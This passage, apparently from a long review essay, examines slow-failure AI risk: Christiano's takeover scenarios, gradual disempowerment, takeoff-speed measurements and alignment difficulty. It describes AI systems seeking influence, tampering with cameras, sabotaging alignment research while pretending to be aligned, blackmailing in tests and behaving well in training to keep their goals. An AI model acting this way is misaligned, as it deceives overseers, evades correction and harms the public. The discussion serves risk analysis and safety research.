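Zvi Mowshowitz also doubted that the problems were new, but he drew nearly the opposite conclusion. He asked whether Christiano was describing a future AI catastrophe or just current events. In his view, existing machine learning had already made bad metrics much worse, and civilisation had little ability left to achieve anything it couldn't measure quickly. He also saw early forms of influence-seeking. When an algorithm gains influence, people pay attention to it and feed it, so it gains more. He thought companies, media properties and whole ways of life were subject to the same selection.

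Mowshowitz asked what someone who believed slow-failure stories should do next. The only answer he received was to get a job at a company that controls an important algorithm, which does not amount to a research programme. His exchange shows why the objection has some merit, since a description of nearly everything wrong with modern institutions gives a researcher little idea where to start.

An old problem can still become fatal, but it has a history, and writers who predict that it will get much worse need to explain what will change. Richard Ngo used that history to test the "bang" half of the essay, in which many AI systems turn on people during a crisis. He pointed out that we might not recover if every world leader launched a coup at the same moment, but that this is unlikely unless the leaders have strong ways to coordinate. He expected the most influential AI systems to have the most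 to lose from a collapse, and therefore to police one another.

Wei Dai replied with the example of China's Warlord Era, when many military commanders became independent rulers without strong agreement among themselves. He thought leaders today refrain from coups mainly because they can't see what they would gain. History therefore offers both a precedent for this kind of collapse and some reassurance. Ngo later reread the essay for concrete examples of influence-seeking systems, found it very vague, and lowered his confidence in the scenario. For instance, the essay did not specify whether AI systems would need to control armies before a collapse became irreversible.

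### How Vox retold the essay

That vagueness had consequences outside the field. Dylan Matthews's article for the news site Vox, "AI disaster won't look like the Terminator. It'll be creepier", was mostly about Christiano's two scenarios. Matthews wrote that the "whimper" scenario envisioned human irrelevance, not exactly human extinction. In his account of the "bang", AI systems learn to influence people the way a start-up founder influences investors. Society then breaks down, and some people still follow the advice of the machines that caused the breakdown.

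Shulman brought up the Vox article in the comments on *What failure looks like* and blamed Christiano's phrasing, which he said systematically misled readers into thinking that no robot armies would seize control. Vox also misunderstood where influence-seeking comes from. In Christiano's argument, training selects for it, whether or not the systems are charming.

Christiano agreed that Vox had made this mistake. He said he had chosen "influence" over "power" because it was more specific, and that he counted controlling the military as a central example, though he admitted few readers would think of it. He considered the article's account of the "whimper" more accurate, but wrote that the "bang" scenario "really is more like Terminator". He also corrected its claim that influence-seeking is dangerous because it makes an AI worse at its job. He said the danger is that the systems will eventually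 be in conflict with people, and may be far more capable than them.

Christiano then said that his "whimper" scenario had left out a robot takeover, which he expected to follow perhaps about a year later. He had focused on the period before the takeover because that was the last time anyone could have changed the outcome. He admitted that this made the timing misleading. If people saw a Dyson sphere (a vast structure that captures a star's energy) in 2050, he said, it wasn't clear that anyone would care what had happened in 2048 and 2049. He thought the most misleading sentence was the last one in the whimper half, about our values becoming one force among many as we spread through the stars.

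Christiano had a technical reason for leaving the robots out. He thought developers could probably train systems to avoid killing people, for example by rewarding actions that led to videos people found acceptable. Readers who pictured the problem as preventing a massacre might be satisfied with a solution like that, which he regarded as totally inadequate. In his scenario, the videos still look fine after things have gone badly wrong, and nobody understands the situation well enough to see why. Shulman reminded him that he had written about AI systems that tamper with cameras. Christiano answered that most plans to do so would show early signs that a weaker AI could recognise, so this defence should hold until quite late.

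Christiano removed the violence to keep readers' attention on the technical difficulty, but one prominent retelling left out the technical difficulty as well. It turned an argument about what training selects for into a story about persuasive machines, which sounds much more like a problem of advertising and political campaigning. The misreading was not absurd, since Vanessa Kosoy could easily imagine an AI taking over mainly by persuasion and eliminating people as an afterthought. The retelling is also only one article, so it can't show how often other readers made the same mistake.

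Specialists could misread the essay too. Wei Dai at first took it to be about AI risk in general, and missed the sentence that limited it to what happens "if we fail to solve intent alignment". He put this down partly to a formatting bug on the site where he read it. He worried that readers would remember one vivid story and think only about that danger, unless the writer stressed that it was one risk out of many. Christiano said he wanted to describe failure under something like business as usual, so that people could separate doubts about whether there was any risk from doubts about a very fast takeoff or a war. The choice suits that purpose, but it also makes the scenario easy to mistake for business as usual.

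### The Terminator comparison

The correction reached a wider audience through *AI Risk is like Terminator; Stop Saying it's Not* (2022), by the pseudonymous writer skluug, who claimed no relevant expertise. People who explain AI risk to the public often begin by denying that it resembles the film. skluug thought the denial was inaccurate, because the film and the real concern both depend on the ideas that people may build AI more powerful than themselves and that it may not share their goals.

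Critics of the comparison usually say that real AI would not hate humanity. skluug replied that Skynet, the AI in the Terminator films, doesn't hate anyone either. It attacks because it sees people as a threat, and in the second film it attacks after its operators panic and try to switch it off. This behavior is close to influence-seeking. Matthews had also described Skynet as a machine that people deliberately built to slaughter other people. He replied to skluug that he hadn't seen the film in a while and promised to be clearer about what "influence" means.

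skluug suspected that many people reject the comparison because they don't want to sound silly. But the plot sounds silly largely because a machine tries to exterminate humanity, so if that is the worry, they can't avoid sounding silly by describing it as something else. skluug also thought popular films could be useful, quoting the philosopher Toby Ord on how *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon* had helped to build political support for asteroid defence. Matthew Yglesias, the journalist whose podcast interview had prompted the essay, agreed in *The case for Terminator analogies*. He noted one difficulty, which is that most people remember Arnold Schwarzenegger as a time-travelling android who gets into fights, and have forgotten the part about AI. A commenter on skluug's essay raised another. Machine-learning engineers and policy officials tend to prefer practical arguments, and the comparison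 might put off the very people who matter most.

This is a dispute about communication, and it can't establish which scenario is likely. It does weaken the governance objection to the "bang", because a coordinated seizure of military power is not an ordinary regulatory problem, even if it begins quietly. It weakens the objection to the "whimper" much less, and the objection to *Gradual Disempowerment* not at all, because that paper's scenario never requires a hostile machine.

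### Institutions that needed people

When Kulveit and his co-authors announced *Gradual Disempowerment*, one commenter, who had only skimmed the full paper, agreed with its conclusions but disputed its claim to be distinct. The commenter said that people had long been losing power to bureaucracies and corporations, and that AI would continue the trend. The commenter also thought the authors were too generous about the past. In the commenter's view, people had benefited from economic growth even though the economy was poorly aligned with them, and the longer a country maximises GDP while ignoring inequality, the further the result moves from what a democracy is supposed to deliver. The commenter argued that AI systems would have to act against human goals to complete the process, which made it an old trend followed by an ordinary alignment failure, and complained that the authors had not discussed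 how solving technical alignment would help.

Another reader answered that bureaucracies and corporations have always needed to keep some people healthy and content enough to run them, and AI removes that need. The commenter thought this was only part of the explanation, adding that companies can do only what they can persuade people to do, their directors share at least some human values, and employees can report crimes. One of the paper's authors replied that this was their point: an institution that relies on people can do only what people can think of and are willing to carry out.

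Kulveit and colleagues give the best answer to the governance objection. They acknowledge that the harms are old, citing the tobacco industry, which for decades used its money to shape laws and public attitudes, and governments that seized their citizens' property. But they add that even these institutions depended on people, which left people with some influence and eventually brought down systems that failed to meet basic needs.

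The effect is easiest to see in states. Following the historical sociologist Charles Tilly, the authors argue that governments extended education and political rights partly because they needed skilled workers and motivated soldiers. They say this need also helped turn South Korea and Taiwan from autocracies into democracies within two generations. A government also can't be too cruel to the population that supplies its police and soldiers, since they might refuse orders or let someone else overthrow it. Automated forces would have no relatives among the protesters to give them a reason to refuse. With good enough surveillance, a government might even stop a protest before it began.

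The historical evidence that institutions behave better when they depend on people is suggestive but indirect. Many things besides a need for workers contributed to democracy in South Korea and Taiwan, and slavery shows that a state or an employer can need people's labour and still treat them terribly. Dependence on people has limited how bad institutions could become and still remain in power, but that limit allowed genocide. The governance objection, however, assumes that ordinary political tools will keep working. Many of those tools, such as strikes, tax revolts and officials' refusal to obey, work because the people using them are needed. AI could weaken all of these at once, which ordinary governance problems such as lobbying and bad statistics have never done.

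The commenter's final step isn't strictly necessary either, because citizens could lose their influence to a ministry even if all its AI systems obey it. This scenario doesn't settle what the people who run the ministry would choose to do.

### What the proposed remedies would involve

The remedies in *Gradual Disempowerment* are a more direct test of whether the subject has turned into ordinary governance. Sorted by the kind of work they need, the main proposals look like this:

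| Kind of work | Proposals |
|---|---|
| Technical research | Test whether models can sway emotions, write persuasive prose or invent ideologies; build AI delegates that represent people faithfully; build tools for forecasting and bargaining; study how people relate to large multi-agent systems; develop "ecosystem alignment" |
| Measurement | Track AI's share of GDP and its unsupervised spending; compare how much popular culture people and AI produce; record the complexity of laws and the role of AI in courts and security forces; look for early signs that a loss of influence in one area is causing losses elsewhere |
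| Regulation | Require human oversight of critical decisions; limit what AI may do or own; tax AI revenue and use it to subsidise human participation; require AI systems or their outputs to be understandable |
| Institutional reform | Make democratic procedures faster and more representative; make institutions robust to human obsolescence; encourage cultural norms that favour human agency |

Some of these fall into more than one category. A legal requirement that AI be understandable, for example, is useless until researchers know how to meet it. Even so, well over half of the list is work for economists, lawyers, statisticians and political scientists. Kulveit and colleagues call the task highly interdisciplinary and name economics, political science, sociology and anthropology among the fields it needs, so they would not regard this as a criticism.

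The technical proposals also fall somewhat outside the usual alignment problem. Testing models for persuasiveness resembles AI laboratories' existing tests for other dangerous abilities. Ecosystem alignment is so far mostly a name for a field the authors hope to build from systems ecology, institutional economics and complexity science. AI delegates would depend on intent alignment, because a disloyal delegate would make matters worse. Human oversight also depends on it to some degree. As the commenter on the announcement pointed out, keeping people involved in decisions does little good if misaligned and increasingly powerful systems are really in charge.

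Companies could game measurements of human influence, as Christiano's essay would lead us to expect. If a government taxes or restricts companies according to the fraction of decisions that AI makes, they have a reason to have a person sign every decision that AI makes. The official figure would then look reassuring while human influence continued to fall. The indicators may be more useful for research, where nobody gains much by distorting them, than as legal targets.

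The authors acknowledge that regulation has limits. Their rules would mean giving up some of the benefits of AI, and the more a rule requires companies to give up, the more they gain by evading it. Countries that accept the loss may also fall behind, leaving the most powerful economies in the countries whose people have the least control. The authors are no more confident about giving voters more power, because a direct democracy might be more vulnerable to a culture that AI had already distorted.

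The governance objection is therefore largely right about the causes of slow failure and about most of the proposed remedies, but it doesn't follow that familiar remedies will be enough. The authors argue that a tax or an oversight rule works only while the state has some reason to enforce it for its citizens, and they expect that reason to weaken as AI replaces human work. If the authors are right, governments would need to adopt these measures while they still depend on their citizens, which is also when the danger is hardest to see.

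## How much depends on the speed of AI progress

If governments will protect their citizens only while they depend on those citizens, the length of that period matters a great deal. The speed of AI progress also affects whether a slow failure could happen at all. In Christiano's 2019 essay and in Critch's production web, companies, police forces and armies come to rely on AI before any single system can take over. If one laboratory's system went from unremarkable to unstoppable in a few weeks, those institutions would not have time to become reliant on AI.

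In his 2018 essay on takeoff speeds, Christiano wrote that he and people who expected a fast takeoff mostly disagreed about what would happen before anyone built very powerful AI. He expected weaker systems to have transformed the world by then, so he imagined people planning while "everything is already going crazy". The others imagined a world much like 2018's, except that somebody was about to gain a decisive advantage. One commenter on the essay thought the dispute with MIRI was less about months or years than about whether systems nearly as capable as the decisive one would come first.

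### Measuring a takeoff

In the same essay, Christiano proposed a test based on world output, the value of everything the world economy produces. Takeoff is slow if output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. The four-year period must end before the one-year period begins, because otherwise every growing economy would pass. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 per cent a year, compared with roughly 3 per cent today.

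AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, compares this test with the definitions in Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. Bostrom calls a takeoff slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if it lasts months or years, and fast if it lasts minutes to days. Much of what Christiano calls slow would be moderate on Bostrom's scale.

*"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* argues that people predictably misunderstand "slow" to mean that powerful AI is far away. The essay recommends "smooth" and "sharp" instead, with "continuous" as acceptable. Progress is continuous if each AI system is only a little better than the one before, however soon the next one arrives. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares it to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but steep. The article discusses a model by the researcher Tom Davidson,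 who predicted that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20 per cent of all jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them. He expected significantly superhuman AI within another year.

A simple example in *A slow takeoff might still look fast* shows how abrupt a "slow" takeoff could be. AI can do everything people do, so world output is the sum of what each produces, and AI output triples every year. If human output stays at 1 and AI output starts at 1/81, the figures are:

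| Year | AI output at the end of the year | Growth of world output during the year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 2% |
| 2 | 0.11 | 7% |
| 3 | 0.33 | 20% |
| 4 | 1 | 50% |
| 5 | 3 | 100% |

Over the first four years world output rises by a factor of 1.98, and ordinary growth in human output would carry it past 2, so this takeoff barely counts as slow. If AI output quadrupled every year instead, the first one-year doubling of world output would begin when AI produced half as much as people. World output would have grown by only about half in the four years before that, so this would count as fast, even though the two takeoffs would feel much the same to anyone living through them.

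World output is also an indirect measure of danger. Yudkowsky has said he mainly expects growth to stay at about 5 per cent a year until everybody suddenly dies, in which case Christiano's test would have nothing to measure. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argued that people would probably pass the point of no return before the economy sped up. He once put the chance of a fast takeoff at 70 per cent by his own intuitive definition and about 85 per cent by Christiano's.

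### What changes when progress is slower

In *What failure looks like*, Christiano concedes that a fast enough takeoff would look more like the older picture, with the failure occurring inside one laboratory. His scenarios assume fairly broad deployment of AI, which becomes less likely the faster progress is. He also says the problems are worse if progress is relatively fast, though he would still be scared if people had several years.

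This concession barely weakens Christiano's case, because he wants researchers to align AI systems, and a laboratory has to do that at any speed. It weakens Critch's and Kulveit's cases more, because institutions outside the laboratory need time to adopt measures such as treaties between companies and taxes on AI revenue. Even the faster version of Critch's production web, which spreads within months, requires companies to buy the software and put it in charge.

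Kulveit concedes that gradual disempowerment matters most if no rapid loss of control comes first. He adds that gradual disempowerment makes coups more likely, presumably because plotters need fewer willing people once machines do the work of soldiers and officials. A slow failure could therefore lead to a sudden one.

A commenter on Critch's post argued that if takeoff is slow enough, the danger from a single system becomes minimal, because people can catch its failures while it is still weak. Slower progress would also reduce the danger of a multipolar failure, but by much less, because competition between companies continues at any speed. The commenter concluded that multipolar failure would then be the largest remaining risk.

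The same commenter noticed a weakness in the slow stories. In a fast scenario, systems suddenly go wrong and people have little time to react. In a slow one, people must fail to coordinate for years while they have the opportunity and good reasons to shut the systems down. The commenter could find no exact historical precedent for this, though the response to covid and the years before the Second World War came close. So slow progress makes multipolar failure a larger share of the remaining danger, but also makes it harder to explain why people would fail to stop it.

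One reader of Christiano's 2018 essay thought a slow takeoff might be the harder case. In a fast takeoff, the first aligned AI only has to stop anyone from building an unaligned one, and its most capable opponents are human. In a slow takeoff, it may have to stay safe while competing with unaligned systems already in use, so the alignment tax matters much more. Another participant agreed that neither case was strictly easier, and warned against keeping a separate plan for each. The real world will probably be messier than either case, so a plan that works at several speeds is more useful than a set of plans that each depend on a particular speed.

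### Leaving gradual problems until later

Davidson used the slowness of gradual disempowerment as an argument against working on it now. In rough notes on the paper by Kulveit and colleagues, he asked whether people could respond to these problems as they emerge. Early preparation is urgent for a takeover by AI, or a coup by people using AI, because it may become apparent only when it is too late to stop, and powerful systems or people will be working hard to make it succeed. A gradual loss of influence gives people time to watch it develop, and they will understand it much better once it has begun. They can also use more capable AI to deal with it, and if everyone were losing out, they would all have an enormous incentive to fix the problem.

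Davidson adds the condition that the AI people turn to for help must not be severely misaligned. Whether AI could stay only mildly misaligned for years is a separate question about how hard alignment is.

In Christiano's 2019 essay, people correct bad measures, roughly as Davidson recommends, until the job becomes too complicated for them. Millions of automated systems pursuing simple goals then collectively resist attempts at large repairs. This can happen without any system plotting it. A company's lobbying software, for example, might oppose a new rule only because the rule would reduce profits. Kulveit and colleagues similarly worry that strikes, tax revolts and other means of pressure will lose their force as institutions stop needing people. People may therefore be too weak to reverse the harm by the time it is obvious.

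Davidson's argument therefore depends on a period when the harm is plain and people still have enough power to act. Slow progress makes that period longer, so his advice is most reasonable when slow-failure stories are most likely to apply. If AI takes three years to go from doing a fifth of all jobs to doing all of them, a government that needs two years to recognise the problem and pass a law has only one year left. Even if Davidson is right, someone has to start measuring human influence before it falls, because nobody can show a decline without earlier figures to compare.

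Expecting plenty of time can also make people complacent, according to a commenter in a related discussion. People who imagine superintelligence arriving twenty years after the first dangerous systems tend to assume that they can sort things out along the way, so they tolerate continued development more than people who think superintelligence could emerge suddenly. Christiano didn't intend to encourage this. He wrote in 2018 that a slow takeoff would still last only a few years, and that people could easily fail to respond unless they prepared in advance.

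### Time horizons

By late 2026 there was a lot more evidence about how fast AI was improving, though much of it concerned AI's abilities or its use in research rather than the economy. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures abilities with what it calls a time horizon, and its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. Researchers estimate how long each task would take a human expert, then fit a curve that predicts an AI's chance of success from that time. The time horizon is the human completion time at which the curve gives the AI a 50% chance of success. The AI itself may finish such tasks much sooner.

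*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported in November that time horizons on METR's mostly software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year. The best models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

The doubling time seems more secure than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the trend while allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time moved by less than 10 per cent in every version, but the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times were systematically off. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and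 found that tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30 are about equally hard for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, and some of the early progress on METR's chart was less impressive than it looked. The latest horizons are well beyond that range, where longer tasks do get steadily harder for AI.

Performance is less impressive where success is hard to check. METR also asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the results useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found in *Have AI capabilities accelerated* that progress clearly accelerated around the time the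 first reasoning models appeared in 2024, but warned that the acceleration might be limited to work such as programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. Christiano's "whimper" story begins with this kind of gap, with machines becoming very good at whatever people can measure.

Long time horizons on tests also don't mean that AI can do equally long jobs at work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared extrapolations from METR's chart with data on how OpenAI and Google staff use AI. For tasks that AI completes 80 per cent of the time, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Part of this difference may arise because real work is messy in ways that METR's tasks mostly leave out. But OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolation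 implied, which suggests that horizons at work are growing more slowly as well as being shorter. Four months is a short period, though, and staff may change what they ask AI to do.

### Pretraining loss

OpenAI published a different kind of measurement on 22 November. In pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, the model learns to predict text, and its loss measures how badly it does so. Jakub Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that the loss is a good way to track progress because most other techniques only harness abilities that come from pretraining.

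In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed OpenAI's tests of 13 models on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of their training. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, roughly seven times faster.

A model's loss does not measure what it learns in later stages of training. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses, although they were almost three years apart. OpenAI's models improved a great deal in that time, mostly through later training and the move to models that reason before they answer. Someone watching only the loss would have seen almost no progress. Anthropic's chief science officer makes the same general point in *Measuring model capabilities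 for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which also includes Anthropic's loss curve.

The sudden change could also be a one-off. *gw's Shortform* (2026) points out that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for about two years, and that its president described the model released around the turning point as two years of research coming together. OpenAI may have solved its problems and applied its accumulated ideas and computing power all at once. If so, loss should fall more slowly once that backlog runs out. Two broader indexes of AI capability show no similar break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's tentative explanation for this difference: models vary in how much they gain from producing longer outputs. With less than a year of data after the turning point, the backlog explanation is hard to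 rule out, and the loss figures by themselves are fairly weak evidence of a takeoff.

### AI that speeds up AI research

A fast takeoff depends on AI speeding up AI research, which METR investigated at Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026) summarises the result in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI). METR found that Anthropic's AI was improving about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed most of the acceleration to AI and found no bottleneck that would clearly stop it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from competitors, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning. A doubled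 pace also fits both sides' expectations, since both a gradual acceleration and a runaway one would pass through it.

METR's estimate had a large effect on forecasts. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI was making Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast, which put it five months ahead of their group's scenario, *AI 2027*. They now expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down, roughly meaning AI so good that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than do without it. Before the update, Kokotajlo, who expected it sooner than anyone else in the group, had given it only an even chance of arriving before 2029. The forecasters also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually everything before 2028.

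These forecasts aren't independent evidence of acceleration, because they rest largely on METR's estimate. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) had put measured progress at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to about 75 per cent. That grade compared progress on many measures with the scenario's predictions, while the November calculation concerned only how much AI was helping with research. The forecasts changed this much after one new estimate, so they could change again if the true speed-up is nearer 1.3 than 3.

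Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that in November Christiano also predicted very rapid progress very soon, with a potential AI takeover within 6 to 12 months, and called for a pause until alignment and security were in a much better state. This is consistent with Christiano's view that progress is continuous. But he said in 2019 that broad deployment becomes less likely as progress speeds up, so if his forecast is right, his whimper story has much less time to unfold.

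### Fast laboratories and a slow economy

AI research may speed up long before most of the economy changes. In *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*, Davidson expects AI to automate AI research before it automates the wider economy, so by the time AI could readily do 20 per cent of the world's cognitive tasks, it could do more than 20 per cent of AI research. That would make the remaining steps faster. In these older estimates, which assume that AGI arrives by 2100, he gave about a 50 per cent chance that AI would go from 20 to 100 per cent of cognitive tasks in the economy in under three years. He gave a lower chance, about 30 per cent, that it would go from 20 to 100 per cent of AI research in that time, because it would reach the 20 per cent mark earlier in AI research.

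Davidson was estimating what AI could do, but companies might take much longer to use it, because they have to reorganise their work, satisfy regulators and decide who is responsible for mistakes. One researcher who discussed takeoff speeds with Christiano's critics didn't expect that, if AI improved mainly through better software, world economic growth would reach even 25 per cent a year before AI far exceeded human ability. By Christiano's economic test, that would be a fast takeoff, even if AI's abilities improved smoothly.

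None of the late-2026 measurements shows how much of the world's output comes from AI or how many decisions institutions have handed over to it. They are consistent with laboratories developing AI quickly while most employers adopt it slowly. That would be closer to the sudden-takeover story than Christiano expected in his 2018 essay, because the most capable systems would appear before most institutions depended on AI. Gradual disempowerment could still follow, but only if people kept control of those first systems.

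## How much depends on the difficulty of alignment

Whether people keep control of the first very capable AI systems depends partly on how hard those systems are to align. If alignment is very hard, the systems will pursue their own goals and take power once they can, as MIRI's researchers expect. A slow loss of human influence would then be at most a prelude to a takeover. If alignment is easy, AI does what its users want, and the remaining danger depends on who the users are and what they do with it.

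Slow failure is most distinctive when alignment is only partial. For example, an AI accountant might follow every instruction and steal nothing, but word its reports to please clients. One such accountant does little harm, but if millions of similar systems advise banks, courts and ministries, people may no longer be able to tell whether those institutions are working. Davidson also thinks partial alignment is where the argument of Kulveit and colleagues is most distinctive. Badly misaligned AI would seek power, which leads back to an ordinary takeover, and he doesn't think the argument works if AI is very well aligned. He finds the partial-alignment version interesting and possibly plausible, but it hasn't convinced him. It also needs partial alignment to last for years, which he doubts.

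### Failures that come close to success

Christiano set his 2019 stories in this middle ground because he expected people to come close to solving the problem. When Shulman asked him why the stories had no robot armies, he replied that his median expectation was for people to solve intent alignment well enough to avoid catastrophe. In the median future where they failed, he expected them to have still solved much of it. For a long time they could prevent overt failures, such as systems tampering with cameras or killing people, and AI helped defend them from other AI.

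He suggested that he and Shulman might be starting from different overall expectations. Someone who expects things to go well will find close calls the most realistic kind of failure, while a pessimist will find complete failures more realistic.

A simple example shows how much the difficulty of alignment can affect the share of catastrophes that are near misses. Suppose a single score measures how well people do at alignment, and a score below zero means catastrophe. Suppose also that a person's uncertainty about the score follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. If the curve is centred on +1, the chance of catastrophe is 16 per cent, and 58 per cent of catastrophes have scores between −0.5 and zero. If it is centred on −2, the chance of catastrophe is 98 per cent, and fewer than 5 per cent of catastrophes fall in that range.

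The overall chance of a narrow failure differs much less, at about 9 per cent for the optimist and 4 per cent for the pessimist. An optimist can therefore regard partial alignment as the typical way to fail and still think it unlikely. Real alignment has no single score, but the example suggests that people disagree about slow-failure stories partly because they picture failure in general differently, and that this part of the disagreement would remain even if they agreed about the stories themselves.

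### Whether partial alignment would last

Shulman objected to the 2019 essay on the grounds that people would immediately use fairly well-aligned AI to make better-aligned AI. This implies that the middle ground would soon give way to one extreme or the other. The only lasting mixture he could imagine was different places ending up at different extremes. For example, AI systems might take over the United States and China, including their robot armies, while Japan's AI and robot army stayed under human control.

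Another reader asked what would happen when people used somewhat aligned systems to work on alignment, since the systems might aim at slightly the wrong thing there too. The plan would most plausibly work if the systems produced solutions that people could check, but in that case supervising AI would have been fairly easy all along. The reader called it a big assumption that each system could help build a better-aligned successor, but added that if it held, the rest of the problem would be solved almost by induction.

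Davidson makes a similar argument with far more capable AI. During a gradual failure lasting several years, people could set millions of superintelligent systems to work on alignment, each thinking more than a hundred times as fast as a human. Davidson expects one of two self-reinforcing outcomes. If the systems are aligned well enough to make some progress, their successors will be better aligned and will do better alignment research. If they are too misaligned to make progress and nobody notices, they are probably sabotaging the research and pretending to be aligned, which is the familiar takeover scenario.

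Davidson allows an exception. The systems might care only about scoring well on the task in front of them, and want neither to gain power over the world nor to solve alignment. They would hand in research that looked good, collect the reward, and do nothing more to hide what they had done. Davidson thinks people would probably notice, and that their attempts at a fix could plausibly push the systems to one extreme or the other, but he accepts that this middle state might persist.

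It might also persist because people don't want anything better. In the most favourable version of the thesis Davidson could construct, about twenty leading AI companies compete across several rival blocs, and hundreds of smaller firms adapt their models for particular markets. Customers like AI that flatters them and gives them an advantage over other people, so firms spend less and less on truthfulness. A minority still want honest AI, but everyone else hears their warnings as an attack. Developers do little research into what people are losing, because the results would make them look bad. Davidson found this version more convincing than he had expected.

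Both exceptions weaken Shulman's claim that people would improve their AI at once, because people would do so only if they wanted better-aligned AI and could recognise it. Krueger's "ditch of danger" adds a commercial reason for delay, because a partially aligned system can make a lot of money before anyone can trust it.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested part of the feedback loop in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, using automated researchers built from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Each one worked on a single failure, such as deception, flattery or giving in to users who try to get round a model's safety training. It searched the literature, proposed a method, trained a model for about half an hour and checked the result against public tests. Across ten failures, the best methods significantly reduced the problem, and they also worked on models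 up to 4.7 times as large. They beat the methods of 28 experienced human researchers, who had up to eight hours each. Starting from human ideas didn't improve the automated researchers' results.

This is good evidence for the optimistic loop wherever people can test whether a fix has worked. Chen and colleagues deliberately chose such failures, and they cite a warning that automated researchers can be dangerous on tasks where flawed human judgement misses errors. Davidson's score-seeking systems would do their worst work on those tasks. If automated research removes only the failures that people can measure, alignment will appear to improve every year while remaining partial, which would be Christiano's "whimper" story applied to alignment research.

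### Two readings of well-behaved models

By late 2025, researchers could argue about the difficulty of alignment by pointing to models that hundreds of millions of people used. Evan Hubinger's *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), adapted from a document for his colleagues at Anthropic, begins by conceding that, in his view, most current language models are pretty well aligned. If he had to choose between what Claude 3 Opus would want after long, well-informed reflection and what a median human would want, he would probably choose Claude.

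Hubinger remains very worried, because the problems that developers have fixed are mostly ones they could see. He borrows a scale of difficulty from his colleague Chris Olah, which runs from trivial through building a steam engine and the Apollo programme to solving P versus NP, an open problem in computer science. If developers only have to train away bad behaviour they can detect, the problem is near the easy end, and Hubinger expects them to succeed. But he thinks the evidence so far does little to rule out a problem as hard as Apollo.

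Supervision is one of the hard problems he thinks developers haven't yet faced. People can still read a record of what a model did and judge whether it was acceptable. No one could reliably do this for a system much cleverer than its supervisors, so developers would have no correct answers to train it on.

The other hard part is misalignment that doesn't show. Early in 2024, Hubinger had listed three ways in which it might arise, with the chance that each would be catastrophic:

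- Pretraining on a large enough scale might produce a misaligned system by itself. He gave this 5 to 10 per cent, and by late 2025 had lowered it to between 1 and 5 per cent.
- Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, might accidentally bring out a misaligned character that the model had learned to imitate. He gave this 10 to 15 per cent.
- A great deal of reinforcement learning on long tasks in the real world might create a system with lasting goals of its own. He gave this 20 to 25 per cent, and still considered it the most worrying.

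Developers had already seen misaligned characters, but only ones that were easy to catch. Models that blackmailed someone in a test usually wrote down their plan first, and Hubinger thinks they were imitating the AI of science fiction. A model can also try to imitate a real superintelligence, but a weak model does it badly, and training does little to reinforce the imitation. A more capable model would do it well, and if that character were misaligned, it would be much better at hiding its misalignment.

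Long tasks worry Hubinger more. Training an AI to run a company for profit rewards influence-seeking, and with enough of this training, the AI may become a consistent agent with goals of its own. Such an agent has a reason to behave well in training so that nobody changes its goals, and once it does, rewarding good results no longer corrects them. In 2025 Hubinger thought developers had done little training of this kind, but he saw them moving towards it and mentioned Vending-Bench, a test in which an AI runs a small business. Models can now handle much longer tasks, but that doesn't show how developers trained them.

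Hubinger calls using AI to do alignment research a very good plan, but he gives several reasons why it may not spare people from working on the hard parts. The AI researcher must itself be aligned, and people who have never worked on those parts won't know what to ask for or whether the results are any good. If laboratories are racing, they may also have too little time left at the end. These are practical reasons to doubt that Shulman's cycle of improvement would start as soon as it was needed.

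At about the same time, Adrià Garriga-Alonso's *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?* drew a much more hopeful conclusion from similar models. An earlier essay, *Alignment By Default*, had given only about a 10 per cent chance that ordinary progress in deep learning would produce aligned AI. Garriga-Alonso was "fairly convinced" that this was already happening. He described current models as nice and rather naive, and said more training made them better at following their developers' intentions.

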